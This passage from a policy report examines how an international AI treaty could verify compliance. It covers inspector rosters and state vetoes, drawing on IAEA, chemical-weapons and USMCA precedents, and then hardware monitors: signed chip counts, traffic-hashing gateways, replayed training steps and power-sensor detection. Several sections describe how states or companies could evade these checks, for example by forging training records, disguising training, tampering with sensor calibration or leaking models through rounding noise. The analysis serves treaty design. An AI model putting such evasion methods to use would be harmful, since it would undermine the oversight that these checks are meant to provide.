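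A standing roster works only if approval lasts. If a state can remove people whenever it likes, it can reopen the dispute over who may inspect a month before an inspection. The ban on objecting after notice of an inspection covers only the final hours or days, whereas the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism keeps its list of experts fixed between appointments. Even with a fixed list, a government planning a forbidden training run two years ahead can reject the specialists most likely to detect it when the list opens. A roster therefore also needs limits on how many specialists a state may reject.

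### Explicit approval and silence

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement treats a state's silence on a proposed inspector as refusal, while the Chemical Weapons Convention treats it as acceptance. The convention gives a state 30 days to reject names after it acknowledges the secretariat's list, so a state that never acknowledged the list could claim that the 30 days had not begun. An AI treaty could avoid that argument by counting from the day the secretariat sends the list.

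The IAEA later adopted a similar rule in its Additional Protocol, the supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) describes the American version. Under Article 11, an official approved by the IAEA's Board becomes a designated inspector unless the state rejects that person within three months of being notified. The United States had voluntarily followed similar procedures for several years, and it kept the right to withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later.

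Counting silence as acceptance prevents stalling. If Iran had still been applying the Additional Protocol in November 2024, it could not have just promised to consider four more inspectors. It would have had to reject them within three months or accept them. But the rule does not constrain a state that is willing to reject people. If the state rejects all 120 names before the deadline, it has no inspectors, and the secretariat can only propose more people or refer the matter to the governing body.

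### Why joint approval keeps the veto

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues requires both the inspected and the requesting state to approve challenge inspectors. The requesting state's approval stops the inspected state from accepting only lenient inspectors and makes a clean report harder to dismiss, but it does not limit the inspected state's veto.

Because the technical body keeps lists of approved people, states would presumably give their approval before any inspection. But the draft sets no minimum length for the lists and no deadline for answering, so a state could comply with the clause and still have an empty list. The draft also does not specify whether silence counts as approval or whether a state can change its mind.

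Even two cooperative governments might have few approved inspectors in common. If *n* people have a certain skill, and one government approves *a* of them and the other *b*, the number acceptable to both can be as low as

*a* + *b* − *n*, or zero if that is negative.

The United States and China could each approve seven of 15 chip specialists and have none in common. If each approved eight, only one specialist would be certain to have both countries' approval, and a team needs two. To guarantee the four specialists needed for two teams, the two countries' approvals would have to total at least 19.

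The draft also requires the Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself before a team was chosen. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a majority vote, so the veto over inspectors matters more there. Both versions allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but a state that approved no inspectors could prevent all of them.

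A modest change would fix the clause. Each state could reject up to one fifth of the inspectors in each specialty, and everyone else would count as approved, whether the state was requesting an inspection or receiving one. At least nine of the 15 chip specialists would then be acceptable to both states.

### The sugar dispute under NAFTA

Trade agreements have had a similar problem with panellists, the people who decide whether a government has broken the agreement. *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement* finds that many regional trade agreements effectively let the accused government block or delay a panel. Governments have never used most of these agreements' dispute procedures, so the defects are seldom noticed. They were noticed under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994.

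NAFTA's Article 2009, quoted in *Panel Appointments and Rosters in the New NAFTA* (2018), required the three governments to establish a roster of up to 30 panellists by 1 January 1994 and to appoint them by consensus for three-year terms. When Mexico and the United States disputed American restrictions on sugar imports, they had no roster to choose from.

The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2020) explains how the lack of a roster blocked a NAFTA panel in 2001. Under NAFTA, a government could propose a panellist from outside the roster, but the other side could reject that person without giving a reason, which lawyers call a peremptory challenge. With no roster in place, either government could have rejected every candidate this way.

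If a government failed to choose its panellists, NAFTA required them to be drawn by lot. But the names had to come from the roster, and the agreement did not specify who would conduct the draw. The United States argued that without a roster, none of the other appointment rules could apply, and no panel formed. The three governments convened only three panels under this part of NAFTA, none after 2000.

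The United States did not need to reject anyone by name to get this result. An AI treaty that required all members to agree on a roster would give each of them the same power, which they could use just by prolonging the negotiations.

### How the USMCA fills its roster

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), signed in November 2018, replaced NAFTA. According to *Does USMCA Article 31.8 Fix the Roster Problem?* (2019), the agreement's first text still required the governments to appoint the roster by consensus, although a roster would now stay in force for at least three years. The governments amended the text in December 2019, before the agreement took effect on 1 July 2020.

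Under the amended Article 31.8 of the USMCA, which Global Affairs Canada publishes as the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, each government may name up to ten people to a roster. The three governments then try to agree on the whole list, but if they haven't done so within a month of the treaty taking effect, everyone they named joins the roster anyway. The same default applies to replacements. One willing government is therefore enough to create a roster, as *The NAFTA/USMCA Panel Blocking Issue Looks Like It Has Been Fixed (Probably)* points out.

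The governments agreed on all 30 names in 2020, according to *The USMCA Chapter 31 Dispute Settlement Roster Is Set* (2020), so they did not need the default. It may still have helped, because a government had little reason to hold out if the names would join the roster anyway.

A panel has five members, or three if the two sides agree. Each side chooses its panellists from the other side's citizens, so in a dispute with Mexico, the United States picks Mexicans. The 2020 article suggests that this encourages governments to nominate some foreigners, so that they have good candidates to pick later. The American list, for example, included a Canadian. Two Americans on the final roster were not on the American list, so Canada or Mexico must have nominated them.

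A government that refuses to take part loses influence. If it does not choose its panellists, the other side can have them drawn by lot. If the accused government also boycotts the draw, the complaining government fills those seats with its own citizens. The USMCA Secretariat's *Rules of Procedure for Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement)* extend this approach to a government that has named nobody to the roster. Both sides propose candidates, but if the accused government proposes too few, only the complaining government's count. The accused government's section of the Secretariat normally administers the case, but if it misses a deadline, the complaining government's section takes over.

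The peremptory challenge still exists, but in a narrower form. A government can use it only against a candidate from outside the roster, and only within 15 days of the proposal. If no qualified and available person on the roster has the specialised expertise that the case needs, the government cannot use the challenge and may argue only that the candidate does not meet the treaty's general requirements, such as independence and sound judgement. Two panellists in a dispute over car parts came from outside the roster, according to *USMCA Panel Composition in Autos ROO Dispute Announced* (2022).

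The exception for expertise would be useful in an AI treaty. If a company began using a new kind of chip that nobody on the roster understood, the secretariat could bring in an outside specialist. The state could question that person's qualifications or independence but could not simply refuse. To reduce the risk of spying, the treaty could allow only one such outsider per team.

### How the panels have worked

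The three governments had formed five panels by October 2023, according to *The Fifth USMCA Panel* (2023). A March assessment from Brookings (2026) counted four completed disputes in five years, against three in 25 years under NAFTA. It seems to have counted two panels on Canadian dairy rules as one dispute. It found that panels had formed "fairly expeditiously" and called this part of the agreement a success. Its writer had worked on the negotiations for the United States and so had a reason to be generous, but the numbers support the claim.

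The assessment gives much of the credit to preparation, because the roster, procedural rules and code of conduct were all ready when the agreement took effect. The Congressional Research Service warned in January 2020 that the USMCA still did not specify who would conduct the draws, but that gap does not appear to have stopped any of the completed cases.

Governments can disobey a panel even when it is drawn from a roster. In March 2026 the United States had still not settled the car dispute it had lost to Canada and Mexico. On 1 July it declined to renew the USMCA itself, according to Brookings' *USMCA fails to renew—but it's not over yet* (2026). The agreement stays in force until 2036 with yearly reviews, while the United States taxes about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50% (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026).

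The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a standing Appellate Body to hear appeals in trade disputes, but WTO members must agree on every appointment. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes an American blockade of appointments that had lasted six years by September 2026. The judges' terms ran out and nobody could replace them, so the body stopped hearing appeals. Under the USMCA's rule, the other governments could have appointed their own nominees after a month.

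### Panellists who visit workplaces

The USMCA's labour panels are a closer model for inspectors, because their members can visit a workplace. The United States and Mexico keep three lists of labour experts, each with at least five people. Each government appoints one list, and they jointly appoint the third, whose members come from neither country. When one government requests a panel, the Secretariat has three business days to draw one panellist from each list by lot. The procedure gives neither government a chance to reject them.

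The United States used this procedure over an Atento call centre in Pachuca, Mexico. It requested a panel on 16 April 2024 and had one six days later, according to the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Panel's *Panel's Final Determination* (2025). In May, Mexico agreed to a visit. The treaty allows 30 days for the visit, but the panel did not make it until May 2025, more than a year after asking for it. Much of the delay came from written arguments. The last three months were lost because a panellist's close relative fell seriously ill days before a visit planned for February, and the panel had no reserve to replace the panellist.

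In July 2025 the panel found that Atento had denied its workers their rights. This was the first time a panel had ruled for the United States under the procedure, according to the Department of Labor's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds for the United States*.

Mexico could have refused the visit, and failing to reply within seven business days would have counted as a refusal. But the panel would then have had to take the refusal into account in its ruling. Mexico could therefore keep the panel out, at some risk to its case, but it could not choose the panel's members. An AI treaty would need a stronger right of entry, because inspectors would learn much less from a company's records than from examining its chips.

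### Who should nominate inspectors

The IAEA and the OPCW propose their own staff as inspectors, while under the USMCA governments nominate panellists. A secretariat can recruit for the skills it needs, but it may avoid proposing people a powerful state dislikes. Governments would make sure their own nationals were on the list, but most have few frontier AI specialists to offer, and some would nominate loyal officials.

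An AI treaty could combine open recruitment by the secretariat with nominations by governments, which could name anyone, including foreigners. The secretariat would give every candidate the same test and put everyone who passed on the roster.

The treaty also needs a rule for what happens if a state approves no inspectors. The table shows who could serve under each existing or proposed arrangement if a state ignored the list or rejected everyone on it.

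| Arrangement | State does not answer | State rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA standard agreement | Nobody | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Everyone, after 30 days | Nobody |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Everyone, after three months | Nobody |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Nobody, as far as the text shows | Nobody |
| USMCA roster | Everyone, after one month | Everyone, after one month |

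Only the USMCA prevents a government from emptying the list by rejecting everyone. Governments could accept this partly because panellists mostly read documents and listen to arguments, so they learn far fewer secrets than an inspector inside a data centre. A safer rule for AI would let each state reject a limited share of the people with each skill and put everyone else on the roster by default.

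A state might still try to reject all 15 chip specialists when it was entitled to reject only three. The treaty could provide that only the first three names in the state's letter count. The state would then have a reason to list the people it distrusted most first, and the secretariat would not have to choose which objections to accept.

### Drawing teams by lot

If the secretariat chooses each team, it can match inspectors to the site, but the inspected state may press it to send someone lenient. Choosing inspectors by lot removes that pressure and makes the team harder to predict. However, a simple lot would produce many teams without the specialists they need. For example, if an inspection needed two chip specialists and the secretariat drew five names at random from 120 inspectors, 15 of them chip specialists, only about 12% of teams would include at least two, and about half would include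 none.

The labour panels avoid this problem by drawing from separate lists. An AI inspectorate could draw two names from the chip specialists, one from the people who read training code, and so on. A list of 12 accepted chip specialists gives 66 possible pairs, so a company could not easily prepare for a particular pair, but a list of three gives only three pairs. This is another reason to limit objections separately for each skill.

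Letting each side choose from the other side's citizens, as the USMCA does, could help with disputes over nationality. China, for example, might have to accept one American specialist on a team but could choose which one from the roster. It could avoid an American it suspected of spying without excluding all Americans. It might also choose the least capable American available, so the secretariat should draw the other specialist by lot.

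### Terms, replacements and reserves

USMCA panellists stay on their roster for at least three years, and labour panellists for at least four. An AI inspector's knowledge could go out of date well within three years. A treaty could therefore separate a state's approval from the secretariat's test of competence. An inspector might keep the state's approval for three years but have to pass a new technical test every year. If each test required fresh approval, the state would get another chance to object every year.

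Inspectors will also learn new skills. A state that accepted someone to count chips could fairly complain if that person returned a year later to read training code. The state should be able to object to the new role, within its usual limit on objections for that skill, without reopening its approval of the old one.

Staff turnover could leave more posts vacant than objections do. Suppose the inspectorate has 15 posts for chip specialists, who stay for two years on average before a company hires them away. If recruiting a replacement takes six months and states then have three months to object, each post is filled for 24 months out of every 33, and an average of 10.9 posts are filled at any time. Cutting the objection period to 30 days would raise that average only to 11.6.

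Reserves would help much more. If the secretariat had already recruited people and put them through approval, a replacement might start within a month, and on average 14.4 of the 15 posts would be filled. The roster should therefore be longer than the list of current staff. The chemical convention puts replacements through the same procedure as the original inspectors, but a secretariat can start it before anyone leaves only if it has people ready to propose.

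Each team also needs reserves for the day of the visit, as the Atento case showed. Suppose each specialist has a 10% chance of being unavailable because of illness, leave or a conflict of interest. A team that needs two specialists and has no reserves will be complete 81% of the time. With one reserve, the figure rises to 97%, and with two, to more than 99%. The reserves must have the same skill, because a lawyer cannot replace a specialist who reads chips' activity logs. A challenge inspection that must begin within 24 hours could not wait three months for a colleague, as a labour panel could.

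### Paying AI inspectors

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the lowest of these engineering salaries is almost four times the highest inspector salary. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives, yet Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW still loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years. An AI inspectorate has little reason to copy that limit, since many of its specialists would leave much sooner.

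Matching the lower industry salary would be affordable. Raising 15 specialists from $130,000 to $500,000 would cost $5.55 million a year, about the price of 180 Nvidia H100 processors in 2025. Matching the $3 million salaries would cost about $43 million. The pay gap within the organisation may be a harder problem, because a chip specialist could earn far more than the director-general. The treaty would probably have to exempt a few posts from the organisation's normal pay scale.

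Part-time work could attract people who would not leave their careers. USMCA panellists work part-time and are paid at WTO rates, with the disputing governments sharing the cost equally. University researchers could join an AI roster on similar terms, although few have carried out a frontier training run. Engineers at AI companies would have more relevant experience, but few states would let a rival company's current staff into their data centres.

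Recruitment also depends on what the treaty prohibits. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop most frontier development, and they acknowledge that some researchers could lose their jobs. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. An AI inspectorate could hire some of the displaced researchers, who would be less likely to have offers of $3 million. Their knowledge would also go out of date more slowly if progress had largely stopped. A treaty that only licensed large training runs would have neither advantage, because companies would still be hiring and changing their methods.

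Inspectors need practice between visits to keep up their skills. Under the same draft, the technical body's staff could test AI models at its own facilities. Specialists could alternate between that work and inspections, which might also make the job more attractive to people who enjoy research.

### Links to companies

USMCA panellists must be independent of the governments and complete a disclosure statement within seven days of their selection. AI inspectors would also need to be independent of companies, and should disclose their shareholdings and past employers before joining the roster, so that states can consider these ties before approving them.

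Strict rules on past employment could empty the roster. Suppose the 15 chip specialists came from three competing companies, five from each. If nobody could inspect a former employer, ten would be available for each company, enough for five teams. If nobody could inspect a former employer's competitor either, no specialists would be left for any of the three. A treaty that barred only people who had left within the past two years would admit some of them, but their knowledge might be out of date.

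It therefore seems better to let people inspect their former employers' competitors and to restrict what they do afterwards. They could sell their shares before joining and agree not to work for an AI company for two years after leaving, by which time many of the secrets they had seen would have lost their value. Few would accept such a ban without pay. If six specialists left each year and the inspectorate paid each of them $500,000 a year during the ban, it would be paying 12 former inspectors at any time, or $6 million a year. A one-year ban would halve the cost, but some of what the inspectors remembered would still be useful to a competitor.

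## What remote and hardware-based checks can do without inspectors

Caps, prices, referrals and rosters are all ways to get enough suitable inspectors into a country that might reject them. A treaty could also reduce the number of inspectors needed. If devices produce the evidence, it should matter less who the inspectors are. In the earlier example, Country B rejected the only six people who could recognise a doctored activity log. It would gain much less by rejecting them if its chips produced logs that nobody could doctor.

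Remote and hardware-based checks can work without inspectors only if the devices measure what the treaty limits, and both the inspected state and the other parties trust them. Nobody should be able to alter their data unnoticed. The devices must also cover all the computing that could violate the treaty.

### What the devices would have to achieve

A device that counts a chip's arithmetic operations would suit the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets its limits in operations. It would be less useful under a treaty that banned models able to help design biological weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a limit on operations may not capture the harm that governments want to prevent.

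The inspected state worries that a foreign device will steal data or sabotage its chips, while the other parties worry that the inspected state has rigged the device. To address both worries, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on a simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a device need not withstand every attack by a government, as long as an attack leaves visible traces. The IAEA works to a similar standard, but this approach still requires someone to look for the traces.

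Devices in declared data centres also reveal nothing about hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that as forbidden training needs fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail.

A government that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these safeguards, so Baker and colleagues consider a verification system roughly as strong as its weakest part. They propose six layers of checks. Three use devices: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. They think that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that the device layers "will likely be circumventable" until research makes substantial progress.

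### Remote monitoring under earlier treaties

International inspectorates already rely heavily on monitoring devices. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that they use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The IAEA has cameras and seals at declared nuclear sites, and the nuclear test-ban organisation has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of computing as the main check, with site visits as a backup.

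The comparison rests on few cases. It draws on the 99 compliance mechanisms mentioned earlier, which date from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues trace them to 31 agreements, not 33. By their figures, international bodies carried out inspections in only 21 of the mechanisms, and states inspected each other in the remaining 78.

Neither team gives the number of mechanisms with remote monitoring, but it must be small. Even if all 21 international mechanisms used it, a ratio of eight or more would mean that at most nine of the other 78 did. If nine of the 21 and four of the 78 used it, the ratio would be 8.4, and finding one more case among the 78 would lower it to 6.7.

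The data also do not show that devices replaced people. An organisation with hundreds of sites has more reason to install cameras than two states watching a few missile factories. International bodies relied most on devices, but they also did most of the confrontational checking. Chennery and colleagues found that they carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data. A host can interfere with devices as well as people, as Iran did when it restricted the IAEA's cameras in 2021.

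A device on an AI chip would have a harder job than most of these, because it would have to provide evidence of what the chip computed without revealing the company's secrets. A seal, for example, only has to show whether someone opened a container.

### Certificates signed by the chip

The most direct evidence would come from the chip. When the chip starts up, a feature called secure boot checks that it is running approved system software. That software records which code, data and model the chip handles. The chip then signs the record with a secret key that its owner cannot read, and the inspectorate checks the signature with the matching public key.

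A company might hand over some certificates and hide others. To prevent this, the chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it issues. Each certificate could also state how much computing the job took, so a missing one would leave a gap in the total.

These certificates would support the claims that a particular model came from the declared code and data and that the company declared all its work on those chips. A related feature, confidential computing, would protect the company's secrets by encrypting code and data so that only an agreed program can use them. The inspectorate could then test a secret model and learn only whether it passed.

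Some of the technology for these checks already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working platform that signs records of training jobs, but the platform handles only simple models for tables and images.

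Security is the main weakness. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 processors would cost $120 billion.

Chips also cannot yet count operations reliably. The H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that the chip's own software can access them. Ansari says tamper-resistant counters still need research and have no working prototype.

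Cryptographic proofs do not rely on the chip's security and could in principle show that a company followed its declared training process. But *OVIG* (2026) describes them as still too resource-intensive and difficult for routine use on large models.

### Fingerprints of network traffic

A second kind of evidence is the traffic on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that all this traffic would pass through. The gateway calculates a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and cannot be turned back into the data. The inspectorate stores the hashes, and the company keeps the original data.

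Later the inspectorate picks some hashes at random. The company must take the matching data to a secure facility, where machines repeat the computation and check that it produces the same hash. If a fraction *f* of the records are false, the chance that *k* random checks will find at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With 3,200 checks, the inspectorate has a 96% chance of catching a company that falsified one record in 1,000, however large the data centre is.

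The gateway also has to stop the company from hiding messages in the traffic. Internet data travel in packets, and each packet has a header with fields that the sender can partly choose. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side commits to its own numbers before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two sets, so neither side can choose the result. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so their timing cannot encode a message.

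The design is unusual because the two sides never have to trust the same processor. The inspectorate calculates the hashes on its own equipment. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass fibre, gives the company a copy of everything that equipment sends out, so the company can confirm that only hashes leave. The company then controls when the hashes go out, and a second splitter lets the inspectorate check that the company has not changed them.

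Hashes protect most secrets, but someone could identify a very short message by hashing every likely phrase and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces.

The gateway would make it hard for a company to send out the results of a secret training run, but it would not stop the run or block every leak. A model's answers can vary slightly because of rounding, and a company could hide information in these variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such software in 2026.

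Nobody has built the gateway yet. A simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out 320,000 megabits per second. Existing network equipment does similar work at 100,000 megabits per second, and several gateways could share the load, so the system could probably be made fast enough. Storage looks affordable too. On pessimistic assumptions, the disks for a year of the company's traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. However, the design works only if someone ensures that the building has no other cables or transmitters.

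Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal more about what the cluster was computing. Baker and colleagues warn that these links carry around a terabyte per second and use proprietary technology, so manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware.

### Repeating samples of the computation

An inspectorate can also check a company's training records by repeating some of the work. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a working system for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The company records every step and regularly saves the state of the model. When it has finished, it seals the records with a hash so that it cannot change them. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the records are sealed, and repeats the computation for each one from the last state saved before it. A result that differs from the record exposes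 a false entry.

The auditor has to choose which steps to check after the company has sealed its records, because a company that knew the choice in advance could carry out those steps honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a similar method that bases its random choices on data that do not exist until the records are sealed.

The method detects large deceptions much better than small ones. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who checks ten of 200 steps has a 41% chance of catching a company that falsified ten, but only a 5% chance if it falsified one. This weakness is acceptable when looking for a secret training run, which takes a lot of computing. The method is less useful for finding a backdoor, a hidden way to control a model, because a company can plant one with very little data.

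The same computation also has to give the same result each time, and on AI chips it often does not. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips use different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this by fixing the order of additions in every sum, which slows the computation somewhat. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Anyone can repeat any step of its training on ordinary hardware, even on another make of chip, and get exactly the same result. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Neither team tested a frontier training run.

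Neither system protects secrets. Donaghy and colleagues published their model and all its training data, and the auditor in Xia and colleagues' system can see the model and the data it checks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method better suited to proprietary models, which repeats small parts of the training inside a protected area of a processor. Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly guarded computer cluster. The inspectorate would supply and run the machines in an inner room, and the host would control the outer room and ensure that only a short result left the building.

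A successful repeat of the training shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result, but not that the company's chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues also warn that a company might, without doing the training, invent records that pass the check. They list better tests for such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

### Measuring a chip's power use

Sensors could reveal work that the company has not declared, because different kinds of computing draw power in different patterns. A chip can report its own power use, but its operator could falsify those reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 processor. They used 930 five-second recordings to train software that distinguished between training, running a finished model and non-AI computing with 97%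 accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as the running of a finished model, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The software caught three of these disguises at least 99% of the time, without having seen examples of them. The fourth mixed small updates into long stretches of ordinary use, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%.

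*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learned what declared work looked like in a GPU's supply current and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time.

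The method can also fail without anyone noticing. The software sets its alarm level from recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of those recordings, one type of hidden training escaped detection completely. Someone therefore has to witness the recordings being made. Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters.

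Power readings contain much less information than code or data, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed a model's design and weights from similar physical signals. Their software worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, so a probe that takes fewer readings might suffice and reveal less. They acknowledge that an external probe requires access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. This is a serious drawback for a device meant to reduce the need for inspectors.

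### Enclosures that enforce the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining measurement with enforcement by sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which handles all data going in and out. The second processors in different enclosures could pool their counts and sign a joint statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The statement would not reveal the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase its signing key and could permanently disable the chip.

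The second processor could also stop a training run that exceeded the treaty's limit. To keep the rules current, it might require a software update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether the chip's owner, a group of governments or someone else would set the rules.

Enforcement of this kind would give a state less reason to fear a foreign specialist in its data centre, but more reason to fear foreign governments that could switch the data centre off. The state might then demand a veto over the rules instead of over inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would protect the state but could also let its allies block action against it.

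No such enclosure is ready for use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early ones may have weaker security and simpler rules. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such security features, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip itself, but this would also take years and require leading chip designers to cooperate.

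### One training run from chip to report

Suppose a company in Country A declares a training run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations on 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The run would take about 14.5 days. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run of this size needs approval from inspectors on site. The table shows where devices could replace an inspector if they all worked as designed and were properly installed and maintained.

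| Stage | Inspector's task without devices | With working devices |
|---|---|---|
| The company declares its code, data and planned operations | Judge whether the run is permitted | Inspector still needed |
| The chips train the model | Add up the computing from usage logs | No inspector: the chips sign their own counts |
| The chips might also do undeclared work | Look for unexplained activity | No inspector unless a sensor raises an alarm |
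| Data leave the building | Check what the company sends out | No inspector: the gateway records fingerprints |
| The company submits its training records | Look for signs of forgery | No inspector: trusted machines repeat random samples |
| The company submits the finished model | Test what it can do | No inspector for fixed tests, which trusted machines run |
| The secretariat reports its findings | Weigh the evidence | No inspector if everything matches |

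Checking the training records is the stage that matters most for vetoes, because Country B's six rejected specialists would have done that work. If trusted machines could do it reliably, technicians, who are much easier to replace than specialists, could maintain the machines.

But the devices would have to be very accurate. The draft requires approval for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and these 1,000 chips could complete a run of that size in about seven hours. A company could invent the records for 2% of its declared run and use the time saved for a secret run. Sensors that measured the chips' computing to within 5% could miss this. Baker and colleagues think external sensors work best where a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

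Repeating samples of the run could fill the gap, but it would take a lot of computation. If the company's records divide the run into 1,000 equal segments, 20 of them are false. Checking 30 segments would give the inspectorate a 46% chance of finding at least one false segment. To reach 95%, it would have to repeat about 140 segments, or 14% of the run, which would take 140 trusted chips for the same 14.5 days.

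Alarms would also create work. If each chip raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's experiment, 1,000 chips would raise about 2,700 a day. The inspectorate could ignore most of these by responding only when many chips raised an alarm at once, since a real training run would normally involve many chips. But even a correct alarm in Kimpson's system shows only that a chip did something undeclared. A person with some understanding of AI training would have to find out whether it was a violation or a harmless mistake.

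The initial approval is the hardest task to automate. Software can compare the planned number of operations with the limit, but deciding whether a new training method is permitted takes judgement. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this checking, with the advantage that the inspectorate could erase what the systems had learned about the company. The researchers do not know when such systems would be reliable enough, and the parties would also have to agree on whose AI to use.

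If chip companies started work now, signed operation counts would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Power sensors, gateways and trusted machines could arrive sooner because they can work with existing chips. For its first few years, an inspectorate that opened in 2027 would still depend on people who can read training logs, and a state could reject those people.

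## Where the choice of inspectors still matters under remote verification

People would still have to be in the inspected country to install monitoring devices, check them, repair them and follow up on their alarms. The state could object to these people as it can to any other inspector. How much it would gain by objecting depends on whether the task needs a specialist or only a trained technician.

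### Work that most technicians could do

Counting chips is the easiest job to fill. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors check a random sample of a country's declared chips. Scher also co-wrote the 2025 draft treaty. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Anyone who can read a serial number and follow a sampling plan can do the check. The inspector must also be honest, but sending two technicians from different countries would make bribery harder.

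Checking seals takes little more skill. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that auditors may want to confirm that nobody has tampered with chips, even those with built-in security features. A technician can see whether a seal is intact and has the right number. Detecting subtler signs of tampering may require a laboratory, but the technician can take the seal back to headquarters, where the inspected state has no say over who examines it.

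Installing a sensor takes more training, though the host's engineers could do most of the physical work. Under paragraph 40 of Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, inspectors may not operate a plant and have to ask its representative to do so. Inspectors under an AI treaty could similarly watch the data centre's electricians fit a sensor, then seal it themselves. They would have to be independent of the host and know what a correct installation looks like, but they would not need to understand how AI models are trained.

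The choice of inspectors still matters at the first calibration. Kimpson's experiment showed that a power sensor can miss violations if someone slips a little training into the recordings of permitted work used to calibrate it. Whoever witnesses those recordings has to be able to recognise training, and a mistake could go unnoticed for as long as the sensor is in use.

The number of repairs depends on how closely the inspectorate wants to watch. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring may need one sensor for every chip, while one per server rack would be cheaper but less exact. Suppose Country A's 40 data centres have 10,000 chips each and 1% of sensors fail every year. With a sensor on every chip, technicians would have to replace 4,000 a year, or about two a week at each site. With one sensor for every 50 chips, they would replace 80 a year across the country.

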